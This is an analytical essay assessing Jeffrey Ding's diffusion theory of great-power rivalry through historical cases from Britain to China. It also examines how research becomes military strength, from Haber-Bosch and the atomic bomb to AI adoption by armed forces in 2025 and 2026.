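Ding therefore rests his case on an older technology, the machine tool. Machine tools cut and shape metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable, so the owner of a broken rifle can fit a new part instead of calling a gunsmith or buying another rifle. American armouries and gunmakers developed the method in the first half of the nineteenth century. Makers of sewing machines, then bicycles and eventually cars adopted it because they all needed to drill, mill and grind metal in much the same way. By Ding's figures, the number of potential machine-tool users in the United States rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. The population grew about fourfold over the same period, so their share rose from roughly one American in 240 to one in 60.

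Ding attributes this spread to practical training. In an interview with Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he pointed to the land-grant universities, which taught mechanical engineering all over the country and not only at elite institutions. Other countries had better research centres, he said, but the United States had stronger connections between its leading institutions, its engineers and its entrepreneurs. German technical universities also trained engineers in large numbers, so the argument depends on the kind of training, which is harder to measure than the number of graduates.

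The German comparison is weaker evidence for Ding's argument than it looks, because Germany started so far behind. If German income per head had grown at the American rate from 1870, it would have reached about 3,990 dollars in 1913, still 19 percent below Britain's. We can therefore learn little about the effects of dyes or machine tools from Germany's failure to pass Britain. The better question is why income per head grew faster in the United States than in Germany, though the difference was only 0.2 percentage points a year. America's cheap land, plentiful minerals and huge home market might explain that difference even if its engineering schools contributed nothing.

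Leading-sector theorists can also reply that Germany did not lead in every new industry. Modelski and Thompson count steel among the leading sectors of the time, and the United States made more of it in 1913 than Britain and Germany combined. By that measure, their theory fits the American rise. The dye industry shows that world dominance in a science-based industry was not enough to make Germany the most productive economy, and that the United States could become the most productive while importing nearly all of its dyes. This one example can't show that leading sectors in general were unimportant.

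### Britain's earlier rise

Britain pulled ahead of rivals such as France and the Netherlands between about 1760 and 1840. Explanations usually treat cotton textiles as the leading sector. Ding puts more weight on cheap iron and the machinery that British workshops built from it, which spread more slowly but into many more trades. He told Schneider that Britain's advantage came from a higher average level of technical literacy among machinists and early mechanical engineers, rather than from a few inventors like James Watt.

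Economic historians have argued for decades about whether Britain's progress was this broad. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that productivity growth was concentrated in a few industries, notably cotton, which supports the leading-sector view. Peter Temin replied in 1997 that if only those industries had advanced, Britain should have begun importing its other manufactures, but it continued to export a wide range of them, from hardware to glass. Temin's evidence supports Ding's view, but the data for the period are too sparse to settle the question.

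### Japan, 1960–2000

Japan should have overtaken the United States if leading sectors decide these contests, but its total factor productivity reached about 90 percent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. By the 1980s its firms had commanding shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and in 1988 they sold about half the world's chips. Many Americans had expected to lose. The journalist David Halberstam wrote in 1983 that Japan's rise would be a harder challenge than the Soviet Union had been. Henry Kissinger warned that Japanese economic strength would turn into military power, and a poll in the late 1980s found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat.

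Ding's explanation is that Japanese companies sold electronics to the world but were slow to use computers themselves. He told The Wire China that foreign rivals don't notice when a small wholesaler installs its first computerised stock system, but that thousands of such decisions drive national productivity. American firms made more of these decisions, especially in services such as retailing, and US output per hour grew about 2.5 percent a year in the five years after 1995, up from about 1.5 percent before.

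The United States also had more people who could make the computers useful. American universities ran their own affairs and quickly set up computer science as a discipline. Many of their students and graduates were immigrants. Japan had a few excellent centres, but its university system was more rigid, and the country trained far fewer software engineers and admitted little foreign talent. Ding acknowledges that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. The collapse of share and land prices after 1990 also contributed, because it left Japanese banks with bad loans for a decade.

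Ding's critics could also press one difficulty with this case harder than they have. American researchers and firms developed the microprocessor, the personal computer, most of the important software and the internet, and the United States also used computers more widely. A leading-sector theorist can argue that these technologies were the leading sectors of the time and that Japan led only in televisions and memory chips. Modelski and Thompson treat information technology as a leading sector, with the United States in front. The American boom of the 1990s therefore fits both theories, and the only evidence that favours Ding's is that people who had bet on Japanese electronics were disappointed.

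In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book in *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang raises a different objection, that Japan was too small. He puts its population at about a third of that of the United States, though it was about half in 1990, as Ding points out in reply. Even at half, Japan would have needed twice the American income per head to match the United States in total output, and nobody expected that. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per head.

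Ding answers that a great power needs an efficient economy as well as a large one. He writes that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at around 85 percent of America's and its total output at 71 percent, so the challenge was real. China's output is now around 65 percent of America's, with a much lower income per head.

These figures for Japan must be on different bases. A country with half the population and 85 percent of the income per head has about 42 percent of the total output. The 71 percent evidently comes from market exchange rates when the yen was very strong, and the 85 percent from purchasing-power parity.

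How one converts the currency also changes the result for China, and mostly determines whether China is a more serious challenger than Japan ever was. Ding recommends a measure of power from the political scientist Michael Beckley that combines total output with output per head, for example by multiplying them. With the figures Ding uses, Japan at its peak scores 0.60 on a scale where the United States is 1, and China today scores about 0.11. If all the figures are converted at purchasing-power parity, Japan's peak score falls to about 0.36, while China, whose economy is then about 30 percent larger than the American one, scores about 0.41.

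### China's diffusion deficit

If use matters more than discovery, China's current lead in papers and patents is a poor guide to its future. Ding makes this argument in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), using the Soviet Union as a warning. He writes that after Sputnik, American observers expected the Soviet Union to become a technological giant soon, because it spent a larger share of its income on research than the United States and produced about twice as many science doctorates. But one study of nine fields ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering new technologies and last at adopting them. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the technology in use there was behind American and West European levels in every major branch of industry. Soviet productivity growth had slowed badly by the 1970s.

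*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) calls this combination of strong innovation and weak adoption a diffusion deficit, and argues that China has one too. Ding sorted the indicators in global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China ranked around the top 10 on innovation indicators, such as the research budgets of its three biggest corporate spenders. On diffusion indicators, such as how closely universities work with industry, its average rank was in the 40s. In an index of access to and use of information technology from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States.

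Ding acknowledges that some technologies spread very fast in China. The government can push through high-speed rail and absorb the losses. Mobile payments caught on because few people had credit cards and the apps cost almost nothing. His claim is about businesses, which must find the money for cloud computing or expensive industrial software and earn it back. Firms in China's poorer provinces often can't do this. In his essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also blames regulation and a shortage of skilled people.

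Hammer and Yusuf (2020), economists outside this debate, found something similar in *Is China In A High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap*: China's scientific advances had not yet brought the productivity gains its leaders wanted. Kang counters that Ding's own book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, which seems inconsistent with a failure to absorb technology. The difference in dates may reconcile the two findings, since World Bank estimates put China's productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.7 percent in the decade after.

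Some of Ding's evidence is old or indirect. The UN agency last published such a country ranking in 2017. He also lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt, but China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. It is hard to call this slow, although the number per worker is less striking because China has far more factory workers than any other country.

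To measure AI skills, Ding counts universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. He found 29 in China and 159 in the United States for 2020–21. He uses this as a low bar for a university that can train ordinary AI engineers. But conference papers come from research, and a vocational college can teach people to run a warehouse system without publishing any. Ding's favourite example of the talent that matters is Yuan Wenkai, who went to an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and now manages an automated warehouse for a logistics firm controlled by Alibaba. The count would leave out Yuan's school unless one of its staff had published at such a conference.

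Direct figures on AI use would be better, but those from 2025 are inconsistent. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used AI products in the second half of the year. It based these estimates on its own usage data, which probably misses many Chinese apps. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's official internet statistics, reported 515 million users of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the whole population, including children and pensioners. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in an August 2025 survey that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI.

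The last two percentages are closer than they seem. China has about 965 million people aged 15 to 64. If all 515 million users were in that age group, 53 percent of it would be using generative AI, almost the same as in the United States. The true figure is lower because some users are under 15 or over 64, and the surveys may define a user differently. Estimates for China therefore range from 16 percent to nearly 53, depending on the source and method. At the upper end, China does not trail the United States in individual use. Use has grown in both countries since.

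Figures for individuals don't settle the question, since Ding expects the productivity gains to come from firms. The US Census Bureau found in autumn 2025 that about one American firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services. China publishes no equivalent survey. In 2024 the software company SAS put the same questions to business decision-makers in both countries. Among the Chinese, 83 percent said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of the Americans, but only 19 percent of the Chinese said they had fully implemented it, compared with 24 percent of the Americans. Full implementation is perhaps closer to what Ding means by diffusion, though a vendor's survey of large organisations is weak evidence. The diffusion deficit he describes in China was probably real for the business technology of the 2010s, but nobody has yet measured the diffusion of AI well enough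 to say whether the deficit exists there too.

China's leaders have adopted much of Ding's advice. Their "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to get new AI devices and agents into more than 70 percent of the relevant uses by 2027. Chinese companies charge far less than their competitors for high-end products and give many of their models away. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that other developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In Sinica's podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*, Ding and the interviewer discuss whether this enthusiasm for open source is closing the gap.

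Cheap models remove one of the obstacles Ding names, the small budgets of provincial firms. But the number of variants doesn't show where the users are. If a manufacturer in Ohio builds its stock control on Qwen, the United States gets the productivity gain.

### Objections to Ding's theory

Using the theory requires knowing which technologies are general-purpose, and Drezner complains that nobody can tell until afterwards. Ding replies that researchers can make a fair guess. Sergio Petralia, for instance, measures how many classes of patent use a given technology's vocabulary. Ding told The Wire China that AI looks broader than biotechnology or blockchain on such measures, in both patents and job advertisements.

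That works reasonably well for choosing among today's technologies. It helps less with the historical cases, where Ding knew which country had won before he chose the technology. Most economists would name electricity as the general-purpose technology of the late nineteenth century, and steam for Britain. Ding uses interchangeable manufacture instead of electricity, and mechanisation instead of steam. He chose them for reasons of timing and may well be right, but lists of general-purpose technologies run to two dozen entries, so a determined researcher can usually find one in which the winner was ahead.

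Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to say in advance which kinds of training system work, instead of inferring from a country's success that its system must have been good. He concedes that he cannot specify this precisely. Britain had mechanics' institutes with evening lectures and the United States of the 1980s had computer science degrees, but both widened the pool of people with the relevant engineering skills. That is enough to test the theory if researchers count the engineers before looking at the outcome. A statistical chapter in Ding's book does something like this for computerisation in a larger group of countries. It tests whether broader software training goes with more computers, but not whether more computers make a state more powerful.

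The evidence on power comes from three industrial revolutions, and in each of them the winner differed from the losers in many ways, such as having more coal, more immigrants or a healthier banking system. Three cases are too few to separate these influences. The economic half of the theory has some wider support. Ding cites research in which measures of how widely a country spread information about new products and processes predicted later productivity growth better than R&D spending or patenting rates did. He also cites an estimate that over 90 percent of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. That estimate is consistent with the rough calculation from Eaton and Kortum's model for small countries, but it is probably much too high for the United States.

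Ding also accepts that invention and diffusion usually go together. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and know-how that is hard to write down passes more easily between people who work near each other. A country that gave up research to concentrate on adoption might no longer be able to adopt much. His claim applies only to countries where the two have diverged, as they did in the Soviet Union. His theory gives the United States, which is strong in both today, no reason to cut research. It implies only that extra money may do more good in a community college than in another elite laboratory.

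Drezner also criticises the book for leaving out politics. If a new technology takes decades to raise productivity, politicians must make the decisions that settle a contest between great powers long before they can take credit for the results. Ding partly agrees. He says the benefits of broad training are spread thinly over the whole economy, whereas subsidised chip companies know exactly what they stand to lose and so lobby more effectively. He suggests that decentralised systems may cope better because local universities respond to demand without waiting for a national plan. He adds that politicians can at least avoid doing harm, for example by not turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

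Wei and Solingen also ask what happens to a country that adopts a technology widely but depends on others for it. The United States, which relied on German dyes, is one example. When war broke out in 1914, the British blockade cut off German supplies, and American textile, paper and leather manufacturers faced what newspapers called a dye famine. The US government later seized the German patents and licensed them to domestic firms, which supplied most of the home market by the mid-1920s. Depending on Germany was therefore expensive for American industry for some years, but the country had the chemical engineers to recover.

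## How research becomes military strength

A scientific discovery has to go through several steps before it strengthens an army. Researchers have to find the effect, engineers have to make it work reliably, factories have to produce it in quantity, and the armed forces have to work out how to fight with the result and train people to do so. Germany's substitute for Chilean nitrate illustrates these steps. Manufacturers used nitrate to make nitric acid, which was needed for nearly all military explosives, and Germany had been the world's largest importer of nitrate until the British blockade cut off the Chilean supply in 1914. German chemists had already found a substitute by then.

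### Nitrogen under blockade

In 1909 Fritz Haber showed the chemical firm BASF a bench apparatus that combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make about half a cup of ammonia an hour. Carl Bosch, a BASF engineer, spent four years turning it into a factory process. His first steel reactors burst within days because hot hydrogen under pressure drew the carbon out of the steel. He solved this by lining them with soft iron and drilling small holes in the outer shell to let the hydrogen escape. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, of which the world had only a small stock, so Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests to find a cheap one based on iron.

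The first Haber-Bosch plant opened at Oppau in September 1913 to make ammonia for fertiliser. A year later Bosch promised the army that he would convert the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and by May 1915 the plant was doing this on a large scale. Together with ammonia from coke ovens and the older cyanamide process, this let Germany keep making shells until 1918. Historians commonly think it would otherwise have run short within about two years.

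The discovery removed only one constraint on the German war effort, and Germany still lost. Its enemies had more men and more credit, and they could keep buying nitrate from Chile. German farmers also needed the nitrogen that went into shells, and with fertiliser, horses and labourers all scarce, the grain harvest fell by more than a third.

The Allies found the Haber-Bosch process hard to copy, even though they had the German patents. The US government built a plant at Sheffield, Alabama, to use a version of the process, but it never worked properly. British engineers inspected the German plant at Oppau after the war, but large-scale production in Britain began only at the end of 1924.

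### The atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany also made the first discovery needed for a nuclear weapon. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both in exile, explained the result within weeks. Physicists everywhere could read about it in early 1939. The United States first used a nuclear weapon in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery.

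Most of the work in those years was industrial. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, which sustains an explosive chain reaction, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest because uranium's isotopes behave almost identically. The Americans built several kinds of separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, without knowing which would work. One was a building half a mile long where uranium gas was pushed through porous barriers thousands of times. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built three reactors to make plutonium, the other possible bomb material.

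According to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, or about $31 billion in 2022 prices. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 percent of that, Hanford for 21 percent, and Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, for 4 percent. The project employed about 129,000 people in June 1944, two-thirds of them construction workers.

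The bomb also needed an aircraft and a crew. The B-29 bomber programme cost about $3 billion, more than the bomb. The air force set up a special unit in December 1944, modified its B-29s, and trained the crews to drop a single heavy bomb from about 30,000 feet and turn away fast enough to survive the blast.

Germany started a uranium project in 1939 but never built a working reactor, partly for scientific reasons. The Nazi government had driven out many of the country's best physicists, several of whom went to work on the American bomb. Walther Bothe's measurements wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, which left the Germans dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that saboteurs and bombers disabled.

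But the decisive step was probably a funding decision. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the work back to civilian researchers. The project cost about 8 million marks in all, or roughly $2 million, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Germany could pay for big weapons when its leaders believed in them. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the army's rocket programme, which produced the V-2, cost about 2 billion marks. Even that sum would not have paid for a bomb project on the American scale, and Allied aircraft would have attacked any plant as large as Oak Ridge. The army's judgement was therefore reasonable, and Germany gained very little from having the physics first.

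### What the wartime contracts left behind

The bomb grew out of a wider American research programme. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed by Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to work on military problems. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects all of its contracts, which number more than 2,200 and were worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

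They then compared "clusters", each consisting of one technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that came from OSRD. Before the war the clusters had followed similar trends. By 1970 those with the most OSRD work were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and was ten times its pre-war level in 1960.

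New firms started near the laboratories and others moved in, and Gross and Sampat also found more jobs in related industries. The wartime contractors and patents that built directly on their inventions were not the main source of the growth. Some of this activity could otherwise have happened in another county, but they also found that American patenting rose relative to foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, so relocation within the country is unlikely to explain all of it.

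This is a much better return than Fieldhouse and Mertens found for American defence research after 1947. One likely reason is that OSRD worked on technologies such as radar, penicillin and early computing, which civilians could use as soon as the war ended. Another is that the United States had almost no federal research outside agriculture in 1940, so the first billions had an unusually large effect. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat themselves warn against generalising too far from the war.

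### Money and reorganisation

Radar and the bomb went to a country that could pay for them and was willing to reorganise around them. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption capacity theory, his account of how these two factors decide who gains from a military innovation. The financial factor includes the cost of each unit and whether the technology has a commercial market, since commercial technologies usually spread faster. The organisational factor is how far an innovation upsets a military's idea of its main job, and whether it threatens the status of the people in charge.

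Rich militaries should gain most from innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits. The leading military may lose out to a newcomer with less to give up if an innovation is cheap but requires a new way of fighting.

Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it also had the world's best battleships, and its admirals had spent their careers on them, so it used carrier aircraft mostly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could launch attacks on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to run carriers this way and failed, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very hard to learn. On land, all the European powers had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the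 mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. If a navy's failure with carriers is the evidence that it lacked the capacity for them, the theory can't be proved wrong. Horowitz acknowledges this risk of circularity in arguments about military culture, and his measures have drawn criticism. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli tested the theory on the spread of suicide bombing among terrorist groups, and in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF they and Horowitz disputed whether a group's size was a fair test of it. The financial half of the theory is easier to check. It explains why so few countries have large carriers, but most people would expect that without the theory.

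### Electricity

Horowitz studies particular innovations, such as the aircraft carrier. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply Ding's work on general-purpose technologies to armed forces and reach different conclusions about who benefits. They expect such a technology to improve many military activities a little and to raise the output of the factories that supply the forces, with both effects taking decades. Militaries that can draw on a large civilian industry and many people with the relevant skills should gain the most.

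Electricity, from the mid-nineteenth century to the First World War, is one test of how research becomes military strength. The armed forces got searchlights, telephones, radio, and electrical systems that let one officer aim all of a battleship's guns, rather than the destructive electric rays that commentators in the 1890s expected. Adoption was slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but did not fully adopt it for another 15 years, partly because captains disliked taking orders from shore. Even after adopting the technology, armies depended on civilians for skills. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

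To show that civilian industry mattered, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, which produced less electricity per head in the 1920s than Britain had in 1910. The Russian army worked hard at electrification, subsidising firms and training scientists. Its electric mines were excellent for the time, but it depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. In August 1914 one of the two Russian armies in East Prussia had 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. Ding and Dafoe take this as a sign that Russia's trouble with electricity was not caused by general backwardness or a conservative officer corps.

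The submarine comparison is clever, but one technology in one country is limited evidence. Submarines are built by the dozen, while an army needs tens of thousands of telephones, so cost alone could explain why a poor country managed the first and not the second. Tannenberg is also a doubtful measure of the value of electricity, because Russian armies with equally bad communications were beating the Austrians in Galicia in the same weeks.

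Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about AI in particular. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argues that a technology with so many civilian uses will spread quickly and leave little advantage to whoever is first. Ding and Dafoe reply that electrifying an army takes more than buying dynamos, and that countries with strong civilian industries could extend their lead. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its military effects may not mature until around the 2050s. That date depends on which start and end points are used. They count about four decades from the first practical dynamos and light bulbs to the electrification of American factories in the 1920s, but they also say that electricity finished spreading through the armed forces only in the Second World War, nearly 80 years after the dynamo of 1866.

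### Why weapons became hard to copy

A military lead is worth more if rivals can't copy it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complex that even a rich country with stolen blueprints will struggle to copy them. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Each part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

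They argue that this blocks imitation in two ways. The imitator needs laboratories, test ranges and machine tools that civilian industry no longer has. In the 1910s a car maker like Rolls-Royce could build a first-rate aircraft engine within a year, but today three screws standing an eighth of an inch too high can ruin a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. The imitator also needs knowledge that nobody has written down. Engineers learn which compromises work by trying them, and on a project like the F-35, with over 6,000 engineers, no single defector can bring more than a fraction of what the team knows. Even the original makers can lose such knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s.

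A Soviet example supports them up to a point, but it also shows that a missing capability can sometimes be one kind of machine that somebody is willing to sell. The Soviet Union learned from the American spy John Walker how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s it bought better machines from Toshiba of Japan, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, in breach of Western export controls.

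Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to imitate a rival's weapons. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, an all-big-gun battleship that made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy minister had discouraged research on turbines and long-range gunnery, but it had comparable ships in three to five years. By the count Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

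China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It hacked some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia, and spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015. The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. It had underpowered engines and, in Gilli and Gilli's judgement, was easier to detect from the sides and rear.

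They add that copying saved China only 14 to 20 percent of the cost per aircraft, but they put the J-20 at $100–120 million and the F-22 at $143 million, which is a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

Apart from the difference in complexity, Germany started much closer to Britain's level than China did to America's. German income per head was about three-quarters of Britain's in 1913, and Krupp already made some of the best guns and armour in the world. In the late 1990s, Chinese income per head was less than a tenth of the American level. China therefore had much more to learn before it could start copying, and would have taken longer than Germany even if fighters had been simple.

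Copying has also not clearly become harder when measured against the time the innovator needed. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, and Germany took longer than that to match it. The F-22 took the United States about 20 years, and the J-20 took China about the same. Every advanced weapon now takes decades to develop, which favours the leader because its rivals stay behind for longer. The trouble with ammonia at Sheffield, Alabama, also suggests that unwritten knowledge already protected innovators in the period when Gilli and Gilli think copying was easy.

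Robert Farley, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Gillis' argument holds for the most complex systems but much less clearly for simpler ones such as cruise missiles. He also pointed out that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of everybody else, a criticism the Gillis took up in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Horowitz, whom the Gillis had quoted as saying that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, replied with Pasandideh in *Correspondence* (2019) in *International Security*, the journal that had carried the original article. The Gillis responded in the same issue.

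### What China has fielded since

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not erode American military-technological superiority "any time soon". Their research ended in 2018, so there are now eight more years of evidence.

Much of it goes against them. Outside estimates put the number of J-20s at around 300 by late 2025, while the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production in 2011. China now fits its own engines to new J-20s and has test-flown the more powerful one that was failing in 2018. It is also adding a stealth fighter, the J-35, alongside the naval fighter that Chinese media had mocked as a "flopping fish". In September 2025 China showed a J-35 taking off from its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, with an electromagnetic catapult. The US Navy is the only other navy with such a catapult. In *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, a US Air University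 publication, McCabe (2026) writes that China's new weapons give it vastly more capability against both its neighbours and the United States.

China's military has advanced largely through imitation, which was supposed to have stopped working. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capability to technology absorbed from elsewhere, whether bought, stolen or taken over from civilian industry. MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government.

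Part of the prediction has held up. China did not catch up cheaply or quickly, and it may still be behind in the qualities that matter most in a stealth fighter, such as its radar signature and the software that combines its sensors. This is hard to judge because both countries keep these secret and no J-20 has been in combat. An opinion piece in 19FortyFive argues that Chinese air crews also lack experience of joint operations, which more aircraft will not provide. The closest thing to a combat test came in May 2025, when, US officials told Reuters, Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10C fighters shot down at least one French-built Indian Rafale. The J-10C is an older type without stealth, and its long-range missile probably mattered more than the aircraft. That fits Farley's point about simpler weapons.

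The complexity of the aircraft had delayed China, but the 12-year lag mattered less because the United States was also slow to replace the F-22, which gave China time to catch up. The United States has brought only one new fighter into service since the F-22, the F-35 in 2015, and did not choose a builder for the F-22's successor until 2025.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union kept up with the United States in weapons for decades while falling further behind in almost everything else. In the mid-1980s it officially counted about 1.5 million "scientific workers", including university teachers, while the United States counted about 800,000 research scientists and engineers under a narrower definition. The Soviet nuclear stockpile reached about 40,000 warheads in 1986, when the United States had about 23,000. But Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet income per head in 1989 was only 31 percent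 of the American level.

Soviet research strengthened the military but mostly did not raise productivity. One explanation is that military factories had first call on good steel, electronics and engineers, while civilian factories got what was left. Military factories also had a demanding customer. Officers stationed in the plants could reject poor work, and design bureaux such as MiG and Sukhoi competed with each other for orders and aimed to beat American aircraft. Civilian factories had a guaranteed buyer for whatever they made.

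The economist Joseph Berliner gave the classic account of the civilian side in 1976. A Soviet manager earned his bonus by meeting this year's production target. Installing a new machine meant stopping the line and perhaps missing the target, and if the machine worked, the planners would raise the target next year. Most scientists worked in institutes separate from the factories, and secrecy kept military research from civilian engineers who might have used it.

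Matching American arms was very expensive for the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated in the 1980s that Soviet output was roughly half of American output, so if the Americans spent about 6 percent of theirs on defence, the Soviets had to spend about 12 percent to match them. The CIA estimated that they actually spent 15 to 17 percent, which left less for the investment that might have closed the economic gap.

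The Soviet Union's weak civilian economy eventually held back its weapons too. Counts of warheads and tanks don't show the quality of electronics, where the country was years behind because it had no large computer industry selling to ordinary businesses. In 1984 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned publicly that precision weapons were making conventional forces far more destructive. A state can evidently turn science into military strength without a productive economy for a generation or so, especially when the important weapons are missiles and bombs that it can build as special projects. This becomes much harder when the weapons depend on a technology like computing, which improves mainly through civilian use.

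### AI in military use, 2025–26

AI is a civilian technology of this kind, so its current military use offers an early test of Horowitz's argument and of Ding and Dafoe's. The most widely used American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, which tried to make software find objects in drone video. It has become the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines satellite images, sensor data and reports to help staff officers find and choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the contract to almost $1.3 billion, and by then the system had over 20,000 users. NATO bought a version the same spring. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army unit using Maven in exercises could use about 20 people to do the targeting work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

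The Pentagon then turned to large language models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to about three million staff. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that his staff were using AI tools to sort through data in the war with Iran, and that people still decided what to strike.

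Horowitz wrote in 2018 that Maven would be easy to adopt because analysing video faster does not threaten any high-status job in the military. He expected more trouble adopting large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, which would compete with piloted aircraft. The Pentagon did have trouble. Its Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds.

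Ukraine has moved much faster with drones, under the pressure of a war for survival. In 2024 it made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces, a kind of reorganisation that Horowitz thinks established militaries resist. Many of its small attack drones now carry a cheap computer that steers them through the last few hundred metres, where Russian jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These figures come largely from people who make or use the drones, and strike conditions vary too much for a clean comparison.

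Russia was close behind. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a new Russian attack drone and found a commercial module from the American company Nvidia in its computer. When hobbyists can order the hardware, a lead seems to last only months, as Horowitz predicted for dual-use AI.

It is harder to observe how China's military uses AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders and patents mentioned DeepSeek's AI models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle using them. Tenders show what officers want to buy but are weak evidence of what units can do.

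Ding and Dafoe were right that the main effects would come in intelligence, planning and communications before weapons, and that armed forces would depend on civilian companies. That dependence caused a crisis in early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ding and Dafoe's timetable looks too slow for simple adoption, since a service that reaches three million people through a web browser, unlike electricity, needs no new wiring. But the number of users is weak evidence of fighting power, and most warships also had electricity long before it changed how they fought. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* said that nobody yet knows whether military returns rise in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is. The Ukrainian drones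 rely on small models running on cheap chips, which could not run the most capable AI.

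## What changes when AI does part of the research

A government that wants more research has usually had to find more researchers. It can raise a budget within a year, but a science doctorate in the United States takes about six years, and in the meantime laboratories compete for the same people. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the growth in US federal research spending had gone into higher pay for scientists and engineers. Research automation, in which AI systems do research tasks that trained people used to do, loosens this limit by letting money, chips and electricity replace some of the people.

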